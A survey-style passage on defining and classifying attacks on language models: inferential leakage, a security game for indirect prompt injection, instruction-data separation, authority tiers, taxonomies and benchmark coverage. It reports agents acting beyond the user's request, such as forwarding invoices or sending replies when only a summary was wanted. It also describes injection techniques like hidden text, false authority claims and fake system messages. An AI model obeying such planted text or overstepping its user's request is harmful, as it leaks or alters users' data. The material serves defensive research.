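A user asks how to forge a bank's letter, and the assistant explains how customers can recognize forgeries. A check for stock refusal phrases would count this harmless answer as a jailbreak. The grading rules in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) give no credit for a response whose only useful content is general, harmless information or ethical alternatives. They give partial credit for useful information that doesn't fully answer the question, which the yes-or-no judge in the standard form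 can't record.

Under the rules, graders must also check for subtle factual errors, since a wrong answer to a harmful question may be of little use to the attacker. But developers can't rely on jailbroken models being incompetent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports attacks that got past a deployed filter at least 92% of the time on three recent models and reduced capability by less than 5%.

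An attacker may learn something dangerous from a series of answers that are each acceptable on their own. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wins if the model produces an output from a forbidden set, as in a jailbreak. An inferential adversary wants to become more confident of the right answer to a forbidden question, using any outputs that help.

Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives the right answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

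p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The baseline here is what the attacker already knew, whereas the game above uses the model's response to a plain request.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, using a smaller model as the attacker and a safety filter on both the questions and the answers. One method asked innocuous questions and combined the answers, while the other was a standard jailbreak. With one attacking model, the average leakage on biology was 0.95 for the innocuous questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack for the innocuous questions and 1.15 for the jailbreak. Leakage was higher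 for the innocuous questions in all four comparisons, although one of the differences could easily be due to chance.

Multiple-choice questions probably overstate the danger, because the attacker only needs enough information to pick from a short list of answers, and someone with a real harmful aim has no such list. But the experiment shows that a model can leak forbidden knowledge without anyone jailbreaking it.

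It seems best not to call this a jailbreak, since safety training was never meant to make the model refuse any of the individual questions. It can still be an attack under the general definition if φ is applied to all the results together, including any the attacker collected through other accounts.

The proposed defence caps the total expected leakage from k answers. If the answers don't depend on one another in ways that reveal more, k answers leak at most k times as much as the worst single answer. To guarantee a total below 0.1 over 50 questions, a service must therefore keep the leakage from each answer below 0.002.

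A service can limit leakage by returning the model's answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the service can return a real answer to only one question in 250. Honest users who ask similar questions also get mostly empty answers, so the assistant becomes almost useless to them on that subject.

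## Applying the definition to prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the victim writes the user's message and the attacker writes only some of the data, so a definition has to specify who wrote each part of the input.

Suppose the input contains a sentence asking the assistant to forward the March invoices to an outside address. The assistant should forward them if the user typed the sentence, but not if it came from a stranger's email. When the system prompt, user message and data are joined into one text, that text can be identical in both cases, with the sentence ending the user's message in one and opening the email in the other. A rule based only on the joined text and the result therefore can't accept the forwarding in one case and reject it in the other. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, accordingly defines the problem only for agents that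 have information about which parts of their input to trust.

### A game with an honest user

The split into system prompt s, user message u and data d supplies this information, provided φ receives the three parts separately. The game then runs as follows:

1. The challenger trains the model and fixes s.
2. The challenger draws an honest user's request u and honest data d, such as an inbox.
3. The attacker writes a text x, and the challenger inserts it into a part of d that such an attacker could really write to. This gives d′.
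4. The model produces a result from s, u and d′.
5. The attacker wins if φ(s, u, d′, result) = 0.

The baseline comes from running the same request on the original data:

Adv = Pr[φ(s, u, d′, result) = 0] − Pr[φ(s, u, d, result) = 0]

Fixing u removes the wins that an attacker in the AIOracle game gets by asking outright for something forbidden. With the new baseline, a stranger who never tested the email can also have a positive advantage, which was impossible in the AIOracle game. The baseline is like Alpay and Alpay's, except that it compares the attack with the original data instead of a harmless counterpart.

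*On Task, Off Track* (2026) lets the attacker insert text but not remove any. This matches the abilities of a stranger, who can send the user an email but can't delete other people's. It also keeps a tester from blaming the assistant for leaving out a message that the attacker removed. Under the paper's rules, the user's original task still determines which answers are correct, even if the injected text gives a different task.

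The order of steps 2 and 3 affects how strong the attacker is. A stranger usually writes the email without knowing what the user will ask. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows the full text the model will read. They say this assumption is often unrealistic, but they use it because it represents the strongest possible attack.

With an agent, step 4 repeats. *RAISED* (2026) models each tool call as changing the environment and adding an observation to the model's input. It defines success as a final state of the environment that shows the agent fulfilled the request. In a direct injection, the attacker writes u instead, so only the operator's instructions in s need protection.

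### Target task and injected task

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first formal framework for these attacks. It defines a task as an instruction and some data. The user wants the application to do a target task. A prompt injection changes the data of that task so that the application instead does an injected task, chosen by the attacker. In the paper's main example, a hiring manager asks a model whether a résumé shows enough experience, and the applicant has hidden text in it that tells the model to answer yes. The attacker can change the data but not the instruction, and doesn't know the instruction or the model.

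Two metrics measure the success of a prompt injection attack. The attack success value (ASV) scores the model's response under attack against the correct answer to the injected task. The matching rate (MR) scores it against the response the same model gives when asked to do the injected task directly. Both range from 0 to 1.

ASV and MR can differ a lot. When the injected task was to summarize a text, GPT-4's ASV was only about 0.4, because the score counts words shared with a reference summary. GPT-4 scored just 0.41 on that task even when asked directly. The MR was about 0.8, which means the attack worked nearly as well as a direct request.

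Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 49 task combinations, using each of seven tasks in both roles. Their strongest attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and an average MR of 0.78. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better. The models date from 2023, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Neither measure subtracts a baseline for answers that would match the injected task even if the attack had no effect. When both tasks were to detect hate speech, Liu and colleagues chose a target text and an injected text with different correct labels. There are only two labels, so a model that ignored the attack but mislabeled the target text would give the correct answer to the injected task. Without an attack, GPT-4 mislabeled 21% of the target texts. If its error rate was similar on the texts used here,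 ordinary mistakes could account for about 0.2 of its ASV of 0.72.

### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, left the attacker out and asked whether a model treats the same text differently depending on where it appears. Their model g has two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Here s stands for all the trusted instructions, including the user's. They take a short request x, called a probe, and compare the outputs when x is in the data and when it is in the instructions:

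separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is a distance between probability distributions over outputs. A model that joins its two inputs into one text has a separation of 0. A model has a high separation if it carries out the probe when it appears in the instructions but only processes it when it appears in the data. However, the formula does not capture which input the model obeys, so a model that obeyed the data and ignored its instructions would also score high.

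Nobody can compute this distance over all possible texts, so Zverev and colleagues estimate it with a "witness", a word that almost certainly appears if the model carries out the probe and almost never otherwise. In one test, the model has to say whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder". The estimate is

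(items with the witness only when x is in the instructions) / (all items with the witness when x is in the instructions)

This version does have a direction, because it counts only probes that the model carries out when they are in its instructions. The model's utility is the share of all items that meet this condition. On the dataset's 9,160 items, GPT-4 carried out 83.3% of the probes, or about 7,630, when they were placed in its instructions. It also carried out 79.2% of those 7,630 when they were placed in the data, so its separation was 20.8%.

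The table gives averages for the seven open models in the study.

| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several prompt wordings | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Optimized tokens added to the prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning gave nearly full separation, but the fine-tuned models carried out far fewer of the requests they were supposed to. The best prompt wording raised GPT-4's separation to 95.3% without this drop. However, GPT-4 helped write the dataset, and even with that wording it carried out hundreds of the probes in the data. The scores without mitigation may also be too low, because the experiment put the data in the user's message, which chat models learn to obey.

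A model can score high on separation because it is weak. Gemma-2B had the highest score without mitigation, 73.2%, but its utility was only 36.7%. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, while larger ones often do both. In the crow test, several models judged the paragraph and then answered the question about crows. Doing both tasks fits poorly with a definition in which the injected task happens *instead of* the target task. If an assistant summarizes the inbox and also forwards it to a stranger, the user gets a good summary and has no reason to suspect anything.

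Separation also averages over harmless probes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst x. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marked every data token inside the model, which raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points with little loss of utility. However, the average success rate of one set of attacks fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. In most of the tests by Pandya and colleagues, white-box attackers defeated two defences that rely on fine-tuning for separation.

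### Authority tiers

A more recent formulation, from October 2026, belongs to PIAtlas, a classification of injections by Damianakis and Psounis. The attacker places a text x of k tokens in u or in a segment of d, so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority and gives a response R that violates the policy in s or the intent of u. The attacker wants the largest value of

Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true]

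over all possible x, where O is the attacker's objective. There are about 10²⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens, so no tester can find the true maximum, and any measured success rate is a lower limit on it. As written, the judge receives only R and O, but to tell whether an action was authorized it must also know s and u, which the game above makes explicit.

Applying the term "high authority" requires an order of precedence. Damianakis and Psounis summarize one from the documents of several AI companies, and the last column of the table applies it to the mail service.

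| Authority | Source of the text | In the mail service |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Hard rules and safety training from the model's developer | The assistant won't write fraudulent letters |
| Full | The platform's system prompt | Rules of the company that hosts the model |
| High | The operator's prompt and most tool definitions | The mail service's standing instructions |
| Medium | The user's message | "Summarize this morning's mail" |
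| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and notes | A summary from yesterday |
| None | Tool output, web pages, files, stored memories, quoted text | The emails themselves |

By default, text from a lower tier must not override an instruction from a higher one, however official the text sounds. In a prompt injection, lower-tier text overrides an instruction from a higher tier that is still below the top one, whereas a jailbreak attacks the top tier's instructions. The tiers are not standardized, and companies differ in where they rank the model's earlier replies.

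Quoted text has no authority, even inside the user's message. If a user pastes in a stranger's email and asks what it means, the email counts as data, even though the user submitted it. So u can contain data, and software that assigns authority by message slot will wrongly give the email the user's authority.

Trust also varies within d. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) labels retrieved documents "partially trusted" because most papers, but not all, assume they are safe. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the target system's policy determines which sources count as trusted, and in one policy these include emails from inside the organization. The paper adds that a trusted source can't authorize everything. A colleague's email may legitimately tell the assistant which room a meeting is in, but it can't authorize the assistant to cancel the meeting if the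 user asked only for a summary.

### Injection, jailbreak, both or neither

Damianakis and Psounis classify an attack as a jailbreak if it defeats the model's safety training and as an injection if it overrides the trusted instructions of an application or user. The table applies this test to six cases.

| Case | Jailbreak? | Injection? |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets a fraudulent bank letter by asking for a scene in a novel, with no system prompt | Yes | No |
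| The same request works although the system prompt limits the assistant to the user's own mail | Yes | Yes |
| A message makes a translation tool write computer code | No | Yes |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant forward private mail | No | Yes |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant write a fraudulent bank letter | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague's email asks for confirmation, and the assistant sends it when the user wanted only a summary | No | No |

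The user types the same words in the first two cases, and the second is an injection only because of the operator's rule. If the system prompt just told the assistant to reply in English, the request would have no rule to override, so the second case would be a jailbreak but not an injection.

Liu and colleagues would classify the fifth case differently. They define a jailbreak as getting the model to do a target task it would otherwise refuse, and an injection as replacing the target task with another. The user's task here was a harmless summary, so by their definitions the attack is only an injection. Counting it as both seems better because it got past two protections, and fixing one may leave the other broken.

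The last case comes from Zverev and colleagues, who gave a small model the role of an email client and told it never to act on requests in emails. When an email asked for a confirmation, the model sent one anyway. Nobody attacked the model, so this failure belongs in the baseline. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) notes that many real failures have similar causes, such as leftover to-do notes and formatting hints. The same email would be an attack if someone had tried many wordings to find one that made the model reply.

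### What an injection can damage

*LocalAlign* (2026) points out that injections have far more varied goals than jailbreaks, because an injected task can be anything. A table in the AIOracle paper nevertheless lists confidentiality as the security goal at stake in prompt injection and integrity as the goal at stake in jailbreaks.

Suppose a stranger's email tricks the assistant into deleting the user's mail. The assistant has altered the mailbox on an order its user never gave, which is a failure of integrity, and the user can no longer read the mail, which is a failure of availability. Confidentiality is intact, because nobody learns anything they shouldn't. The table doesn't cover this attack, although the paper's own examples of injection include an order to send money. Jailbreaks don't fit their entry either, since a user might talk a model into revealing a private person's address that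 it was trained to withhold, which breaks confidentiality.

The table may be meant to list typical goals, but a company whose assistant handles no secrets could conclude from it that injection is not a threat. A safer definition records who writes which text in the threat model and gives φ a separate clause for each kind of damage. Deleting the mail then violates the integrity and availability clauses, and the attack still counts as a prompt injection.

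### Data that legitimately contains instructions

Many tasks require a model to carry out instructions in its data, although Zverev and colleagues start from the premise that it never should. For example, a user may ask the assistant to register for a conference, and the website may respond with an instruction to enter a code it has emailed. *RAISED* uses an instruction of this kind to show that an agent that ignores every instruction in tool output also fails.

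φ can handle this because it receives u. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a system that monitors agents for injections, uses written rules of this sort. One of them counts text as an injection if it directs the model to perform extra actions that deviate from what the user intended. Entering the code serves the registration, but sending the user's contacts to the conference website doesn't.

*ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads. It defines an attack as successful if the attacker's text changes the next action to one that isn't equivalent for the task. This resembles the prediction-change definition for classifiers and has the same weakness. If the agent was about to make a mistake and the attacker's text happens to prevent it, the definition still counts the attack as successful.

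In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested how well models stay within the limits of a request. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In the "authority" version, the clause was a claim that someone had already authorized the assistant to act, or a reference to a company policy. In the neutral version, it was an ordinary request or a remark that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked either for a summary only or for replies. The table shows how often the assistant sent an email when running on LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model, and on SecAlign-70B, a version fine-tuned to resist injections.

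| User asked for | Email | LLaMA | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| A summary | Authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | Authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The first two rows should be near zero. In another test, neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 human-written injections, so their resistance to recognizable attacks didn't carry over to polite business requests. SecAlign's training may even have made this problem worse.

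With the neutral emails as the baseline, the false claim of authority gives an attacker an advantage of only 0.042 against LLaMA, even though the assistant wrongly sends an email in more than half the runs. The neutral emails are a poor baseline, however, because some of them also invite a reply from the assistant. An email that contains no request would be a much better baseline for measuring what the attacker's text adds.

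### False claims that command nothing

An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) studies models that help investigators search seized devices, where the suspect may have written most of what the model reads. The suspect can plant an instruction for the model, or a false statement that might also fool a human investigator. Some detectors check whether a text makes a model abandon an instruction, so they can't detect a text that contains only a false statement.

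False claims don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which comments stating that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

A false claim about where a text comes from can be more effective. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, split the data into a trusted part T, such as the sender's address that the mail system supplies, and an untrusted part U, such as the body of the email. With I for the instructions and x for the attacker's text, they distinguish two attacks by what the model's output resembles:

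instruction injection: f(I, T, U + x) ≈ f(I + x, T, U)

data injection: f(I, T, U + x) ≈ f(I, T + x, U)

In an instruction injection, the model treats x as an instruction, so its separation of instructions and data is close to zero for this x. In a data injection, the model treats x as trusted data. For example, it might mistake part of a stranger's email for a separate message from the user's colleague. The model still does the user's task, but with false information, so perfect separation of instructions and data wouldn't prevent the attack. Choi and colleagues found that, against leading defences for agents, instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and data injections up to 50% of the time.

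They classify this as a kind of indirect prompt injection. Under the PIAtlas definition, every injection gives an instruction, so a false claim alone isn't an injection. The narrower use seems preferable, since "prompt injection" would otherwise cover any lie in a document. Either way, the general definition counts both injected instructions and false claims as attacks, because the game's only criterion is whether the attacker's text in d made the result unacceptable.

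It can be hard to tell whether a request is an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the assistant has no other evidence, it sees the same text whether or not the claim is true, so it pays with the same probability a in both cases. It wrongly pays a false claim with probability a and wrongly refuses a true one with probability 1 − a. These error rates add up to 1, so an assistant that refuses 90% of false claims also refuses 90% of true ones. They conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

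The same problem affects φ. Its arguments are s, u, the data and the result, which are identical in the two cases, so φ can't accept the payment in one and reject it in the other. A tester could give φ another argument for the facts of the world, but the assistant would then fail the test whenever it acted on a false claim it couldn't detect. For a deployed system, it is more practical to require evidence that a program can check, for instance that the assistant pays a refund only if the approval appears in the company's records. An assistant that pays based on the email alone then fails the test even if the claim is true. An assistant that looks up the record has different evidence in the two cases, so the impossibility argument no longer applies, as long as the attacker can't write to the records.

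## Sorting attacks into shared categories

The game for prompt injection determines whether a stranger's email made the assistant fail, but not what kind of email it was. A mail service that receives a thousand such emails also needs to know which ones use the same trick and whether its defences have ever been exposed to that trick. This requires a taxonomy, a set of named categories with rules for assigning attacks to them.

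Classifying an attack doesn't require knowing whether it succeeded. An email that tells an assistant to forward private mail is an attempted indirect prompt injection even if the assistant ignores it. Conversely, φ can return 0 for a result even when nobody knows how the attacker caused it.

### The NIST and OWASP lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes failures that happen without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy, so users must decide that an attack occurred before they can use the taxonomy to classify it.

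The main division is between predictive AI, such as the spam filter, and generative AI, such as the translator and the email assistant. Within each, an index groups attacks mostly by the property the attacker wants to violate. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Energy-latency attack, which slows the model down | Indirect prompt injection |
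| Integrity | Evasion, which includes adversarial examples | Backdoor poisoning |
| Privacy | Membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data | Prompt extraction |
| Misuse | None | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

The last group differs from the others because a supply chain is a route for an attack rather than an attacker's goal.

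Every attack in the index has a number. Vassilev said in a presentation that the index allows precise references and helps companies build products that check compliance. But the numbers alone aren't precise enough for this. Indirect prompt injection has the same number, NISTAML.015, under availability, integrity and privacy, so an email that deletes the user's mail and one that steals it get the same number. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on the group. A record should therefore give both the number and the group. The index has no entry called "jailbreak". The nearest is prompt injection under misuse, so a count of NIST labels would mix the two attacks.

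On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102, a draft successor to its 2025 edition, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, whereas the 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page. This change is sensible because an assistant that sends email can do damage that a translator can't. The draft keeps the same general hierarchy of methods, life cycle stages and attacker characteristics, but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The new term doesn't help readers work out whether the document applies to a mail service. Until NIST publishes the final version, a record that cites one of its numbers should also state the edition.

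The security foundation OWASP ranks risks instead of classifying attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its August 2026 list puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs). Unbounded consumption of computing resources rose from tenth to sixth, and misinformation from ninth to seventh. The blog post *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (2026)是什麼？* (chichi0513, 2026) lists the other five as supply chain, data and model poisoning, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. These entries overlap because one event can involve an attack (prompt injection), a design flaw that made it worse (excessive agency) and its consequence (disclosure).

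The ranking doesn't measure frequency either. Prompt injection is first because practitioners put it there, and by recorded incidents alone it wouldn't be in the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the incident counts can't confirm it.

### What three recent schemes classify

Three schemes from 2026 describe prompt injections in more detail. PIAtlas, by Damianakis and Psounis, classifies only how the attacker builds the text to make the model comply. They treat the attacker's request as fixed and ask what else in the text could change. This gives six classes:

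- **Instruction manipulation:** the command itself, for example an order to drop earlier instructions.
- **Structural spoofing:** formatting that imitates a trusted source, such as a fake system message.
- **Obfuscation:** encoding, translating or rewording the text so that checks miss it.
- **Social engineering:** a reason to comply, such as a false claim of authority.
- **Scenario framing:** a role, story or special mode in which the request seems acceptable.
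- **Output coercion:** a constraint on the response, such as a ban on refusing.

The classes divide into 34 techniques, and one attack can have several labels. PIAtlas leaves out how the text reached the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) includes the first two of these. McHugh observes that security experts describe ordinary software exploits by their components but usually describe a prompt injection by quoting it, and proposes seven components for prompt injections. The carrier is the innocent-looking content around the attack, and the delivery vector is how the attack reaches the model. Concealment hides the attack from people or filters. The context-break makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction. Privilege escalation gets the model to drop a refusal or misuse permissions it already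 has. The payload is the attacker's request, and the return channel carries any results back.

McHugh labels payloads by intent, so two emails with no words in common have the same payload if both ask for the same customer record. If an attack has several goals, the attack's entry lists them in order.

*The Devil is in the Context* classifies the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system. It has nine dimensions with two values each:

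1. Does the system trust the source?
2. Is the attack in one piece or several?
3. Can the user see it?
4. Can a person understand it without decoding it?
5. Does it depend on a condition?
6. Is it meant to change the agent's memory or settings?
7. Is it on the same topic as the user's task?
8. Is it meant to change which actions the agent takes, or only their content?
9. Is it meant to let the user's task succeed?

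The same email can therefore have different labels in two mail services, or for two users of the same service.

### Whether the labels are reliable

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions, but labelled only 8,663 of them. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 came from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each label and quoted the words that justified it.

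To check the labels, Damianakis labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 means they were identical. The class score is less impressive than it looks, because 99% of the benchmark records involve instruction manipulation, and giving every benchmark record only that label would score about 0.68. Damianakis also helped design the categories, so the check doesn't show whether an outsider would assign the same labels.

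They also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes, which had 1,488 categories in total. Of these, 779 matched at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class, but this is weak evidence that six are enough, because PIAtlas assigns any injected instruction that fits no other class to instruction manipulation.

In a more independent test, a program grouped the benchmark texts by similarity without using the labels. When the researchers instructed the encoder to represent how each text was built, the groups agreed with the labels at 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But among pairs of texts from different benchmarks with identical technique labels, only 0.3% fell into the same group, compared with 15% of random pairs. The program seems to have sorted partly by each benchmark's style.

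For the nine dimensions, the researchers compared labels from four language models with human labels on 1,049 cases. Agreement was complete on whether an attack was in one piece and whether it needed decoding, because fixed rules decided both. Agreement was lower on topic. The researchers count booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although many people would call both "travel". They left the trust dimension out of the test because the benchmarks don't specify which sources the system trusts.

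McHugh provides labelling rules but doesn't test whether analysts agree when they use them, and expects disagreement about where one of an attacker's objectives ends and the next begins. To support the general use of structured labels, McHugh cites a study in which a taxonomy of jailbreaks raised GPT-5's detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%, but acknowledges that this doesn't validate the seven components.

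### What benchmarks leave out

A defence that does well on one benchmark may have faced only a few kinds of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis found that four common agent benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, each use only two to four of the six classes, and none uses scenario framing. The people who attacked the defended assistant in the competition used a very different mixture:

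| Class | Benchmark texts | Competition texts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

The figure for obfuscation is low partly because ASB supplies 2,000 of the benchmark texts and has no obfuscation. Without ASB, the share would be about 9%, still far below 69%. But the competition column shows what attackers tried, which may not be what worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this competition and another in the corpus achieved their objective.

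*The Devil is in the Context* examines how properties of attacks combine in pairs. Its nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. Across nine benchmarks, 19 of these combinations never occur. Most of the missing combinations involve rarer properties, such as being hidden, being conditional or aiming to change the agent's memory. Of the 36 combinations that pair two rarer properties, 15 are missing.

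To see whether gaps like these matter, the researchers took 40 AgentDojo attacks that had all failed against GPT-5.6-Luna and had another model rewrite each one so that it depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of the agent's actions. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded against the undefended model. Eight succeeded against the model with a defence called MELON, and one succeeded against it with a defence called CaMeL, which also reduced the share of user tasks completed to 27.5%. The original attacks had therefore made the model look safer than it was. The rewriting changed three properties at once, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference.

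In May 2026, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues published *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a broader audit that covers jailbreaks as well as injections. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and merged the many duplicates, which left 2,521 attacks. One jailbreak method, GCG, had appeared under 29 names. They then built a taxonomy of 507 attack types and placed each type in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are the kinds of defence the attack gets round.

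HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, covers four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover two more, so the three together cover at most a quarter of the grid. Three further benchmarks cover no additional cells. None of the six tests service disruption, although one published attack increased the number of tokens a model used 46-fold. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells in the table by Iyer and colleagues, who nevertheless write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

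The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, even though one cell contains 125 attack types and five contain none. The covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of types reflects what researchers have studied, which may not be what is most dangerous. That is reasonable, but both percentages are poor summaries because a benchmark can "cover" a cell by testing only a few of its attacks, and the number of cells depends on how somebody drew the grid.

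The labels are fairly reliable. In a human check of 200 classifications, 92% were correct, and two annotators chose the same cell for 86% of the attacks they both labelled.

One gap in the grid is indirect injection that gets a model to produce harmful content, as when the stranger's email makes the assistant write a fraudulent bank letter. None of the six benchmarks tests this, but Damianakis and Psounis report that TaskTracker, a dataset outside the audit, contains harmful requests planted in data.

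The size of a benchmark depends on what someone counts. For AgentDojo, PIAtlas counts 36 attack templates, Iyer and colleagues count 629 test cases in their audit, and *The Devil is in the Context* counts 949 combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

### One email under six schemes

Suppose a stranger emails a user what looks like a reminder about an unpaid bill. A line of white text on a white background claims that the user's manager has given approval and tells the user's assistant to forward the March invoices to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant writes a good summary and also forwards the invoices.

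| Scheme | Labels for this email |
|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Generative AI; indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015); privacy |
| OWASP, 2026 | Prompt injection, leading to sensitive information disclosure; possibly excessive agency |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation; social engineering |
| Seven components | Carrier: bill reminder. Delivery: indirect, by email. Concealment: white text. Context-break: none. Privilege escalation: misuse of existing permissions. Payload: theft of invoices. Return channel: email |
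| Nine dimensions | Untrusted source; one piece; hidden; readable without decoding; unconditional; no change to the agent; off-topic; changes the agent's actions; lets the user's task succeed |
| Grid by Iyer and colleagues | Tool hijacking by indirect injection |

NIST, McHugh and the grid all classify the injection as indirect. The white text counts as concealment for McHugh and as hidden in the nine dimensions, but it has no label in PIAtlas because PIAtlas classifies the text as the model receives it, and white text reaches the model unchanged. If the attacker had used invisible characters instead, the PIAtlas labels would include obfuscation, while the other two schemes' labels would stay the same.

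PIAtlas classifies the manager's supposed approval as social engineering. McHugh treats similar claims of authorization as part of privilege escalation, because they persuade the agent to use its tools on the attacker's behalf. Matching category names is therefore not enough when merging two sets of records.

Two careful analysts could put this email in different rows of the grid. Iyer and colleagues count an attack as tool hijacking if it requires the model to act. This email does, but its purpose is to steal information. Their taxonomy has no attack type that steals information by indirect injection, yet they say InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover that cell.

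Changing the user's request can also change the attack's label in one scheme but not in another. If the user had asked for help with the March invoices, the attack would arguably be on-topic, but its PIAtlas labels would be the same. If the assistant had ignored the hidden line, the attack's labels in PIAtlas and the nine dimensions wouldn't change, because neither scheme labels the outcome.

### What an attack record needs

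Labels discard information, so a useful record should keep the material that someone would need to label the attack again under another scheme. The PIAtlas corpus, for example, stores the attacker's text and some details about its source. A researcher who wants to know whether an attack was on-topic must find the user's task in the original dataset. Combining the schemes with the general definition suggests these fields:

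| Field | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, system prompt, tools, defences and trusted sources |
| User's request | A summary of the morning's mail |
| Attacker's text and its location | The full email, including its formatting, in the inbox |
| Attacker's access | Can send email; has no test account |
| Intended effect | The outside address receives the March invoices |
| Observed result | A good summary, and a message with the invoices attached |
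| Part of φ violated | Confidentiality |
| Judge | A program that checks the log of sent mail |
| Runs | For example, 12 failures in 200 runs with the email and none in 200 without it |
| Labels | Each label with its scheme, edition and supporting words |

The intended effect and the observed result need separate fields because an attack can fail, or do damage that nobody planned. McHugh describes a malware sample containing instructions for AI analysts to report no malware. The instructions failed on every model the security company Check Point tried, but the attempt is still worth recording because a later version might work.

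McHugh recommends recording an expected range for the success rate instead of a yes or no. Raw counts are better still, because a reader can calculate a range from them and see how much testing was done.

Publishing the full text of a working attack would help other attackers. McHugh suggests organizations share structured records instead of the prompts. The mail service could keep the complete record and publish only the labels and results, but outsiders could not then check the labels.

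## Comparing attacks by their success rates

If a stranger's email makes the assistant forward private invoices in 12 of 200 runs, the email's attack success rate is 6%. Another email might succeed in 9% of runs in someone else's test, but it isn't necessarily the more effective attack, because the two testers may have measured different things.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out when comparisons of attack success rates are sound. They draw a parallel with medical trials. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on the old one, we can't conclude from those figures that the new drug is better. They argue that studies of jailbreaks often make comparisons of this kind.

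### What a success rate estimates

Their probabilistic threat model has three parts. A success criterion determines whether a response gives the attacker what a harmful request asked for, so it is φ with 0 and 1 swapped. A goal distribution D gives the probability of each harmful request. The conditions cover everything else, such as the attacker's access and resources. Once a tester also fixes how to combine repeated attempts, these parts define the estimand, which is the true probability of success that a measured rate is meant to estimate.

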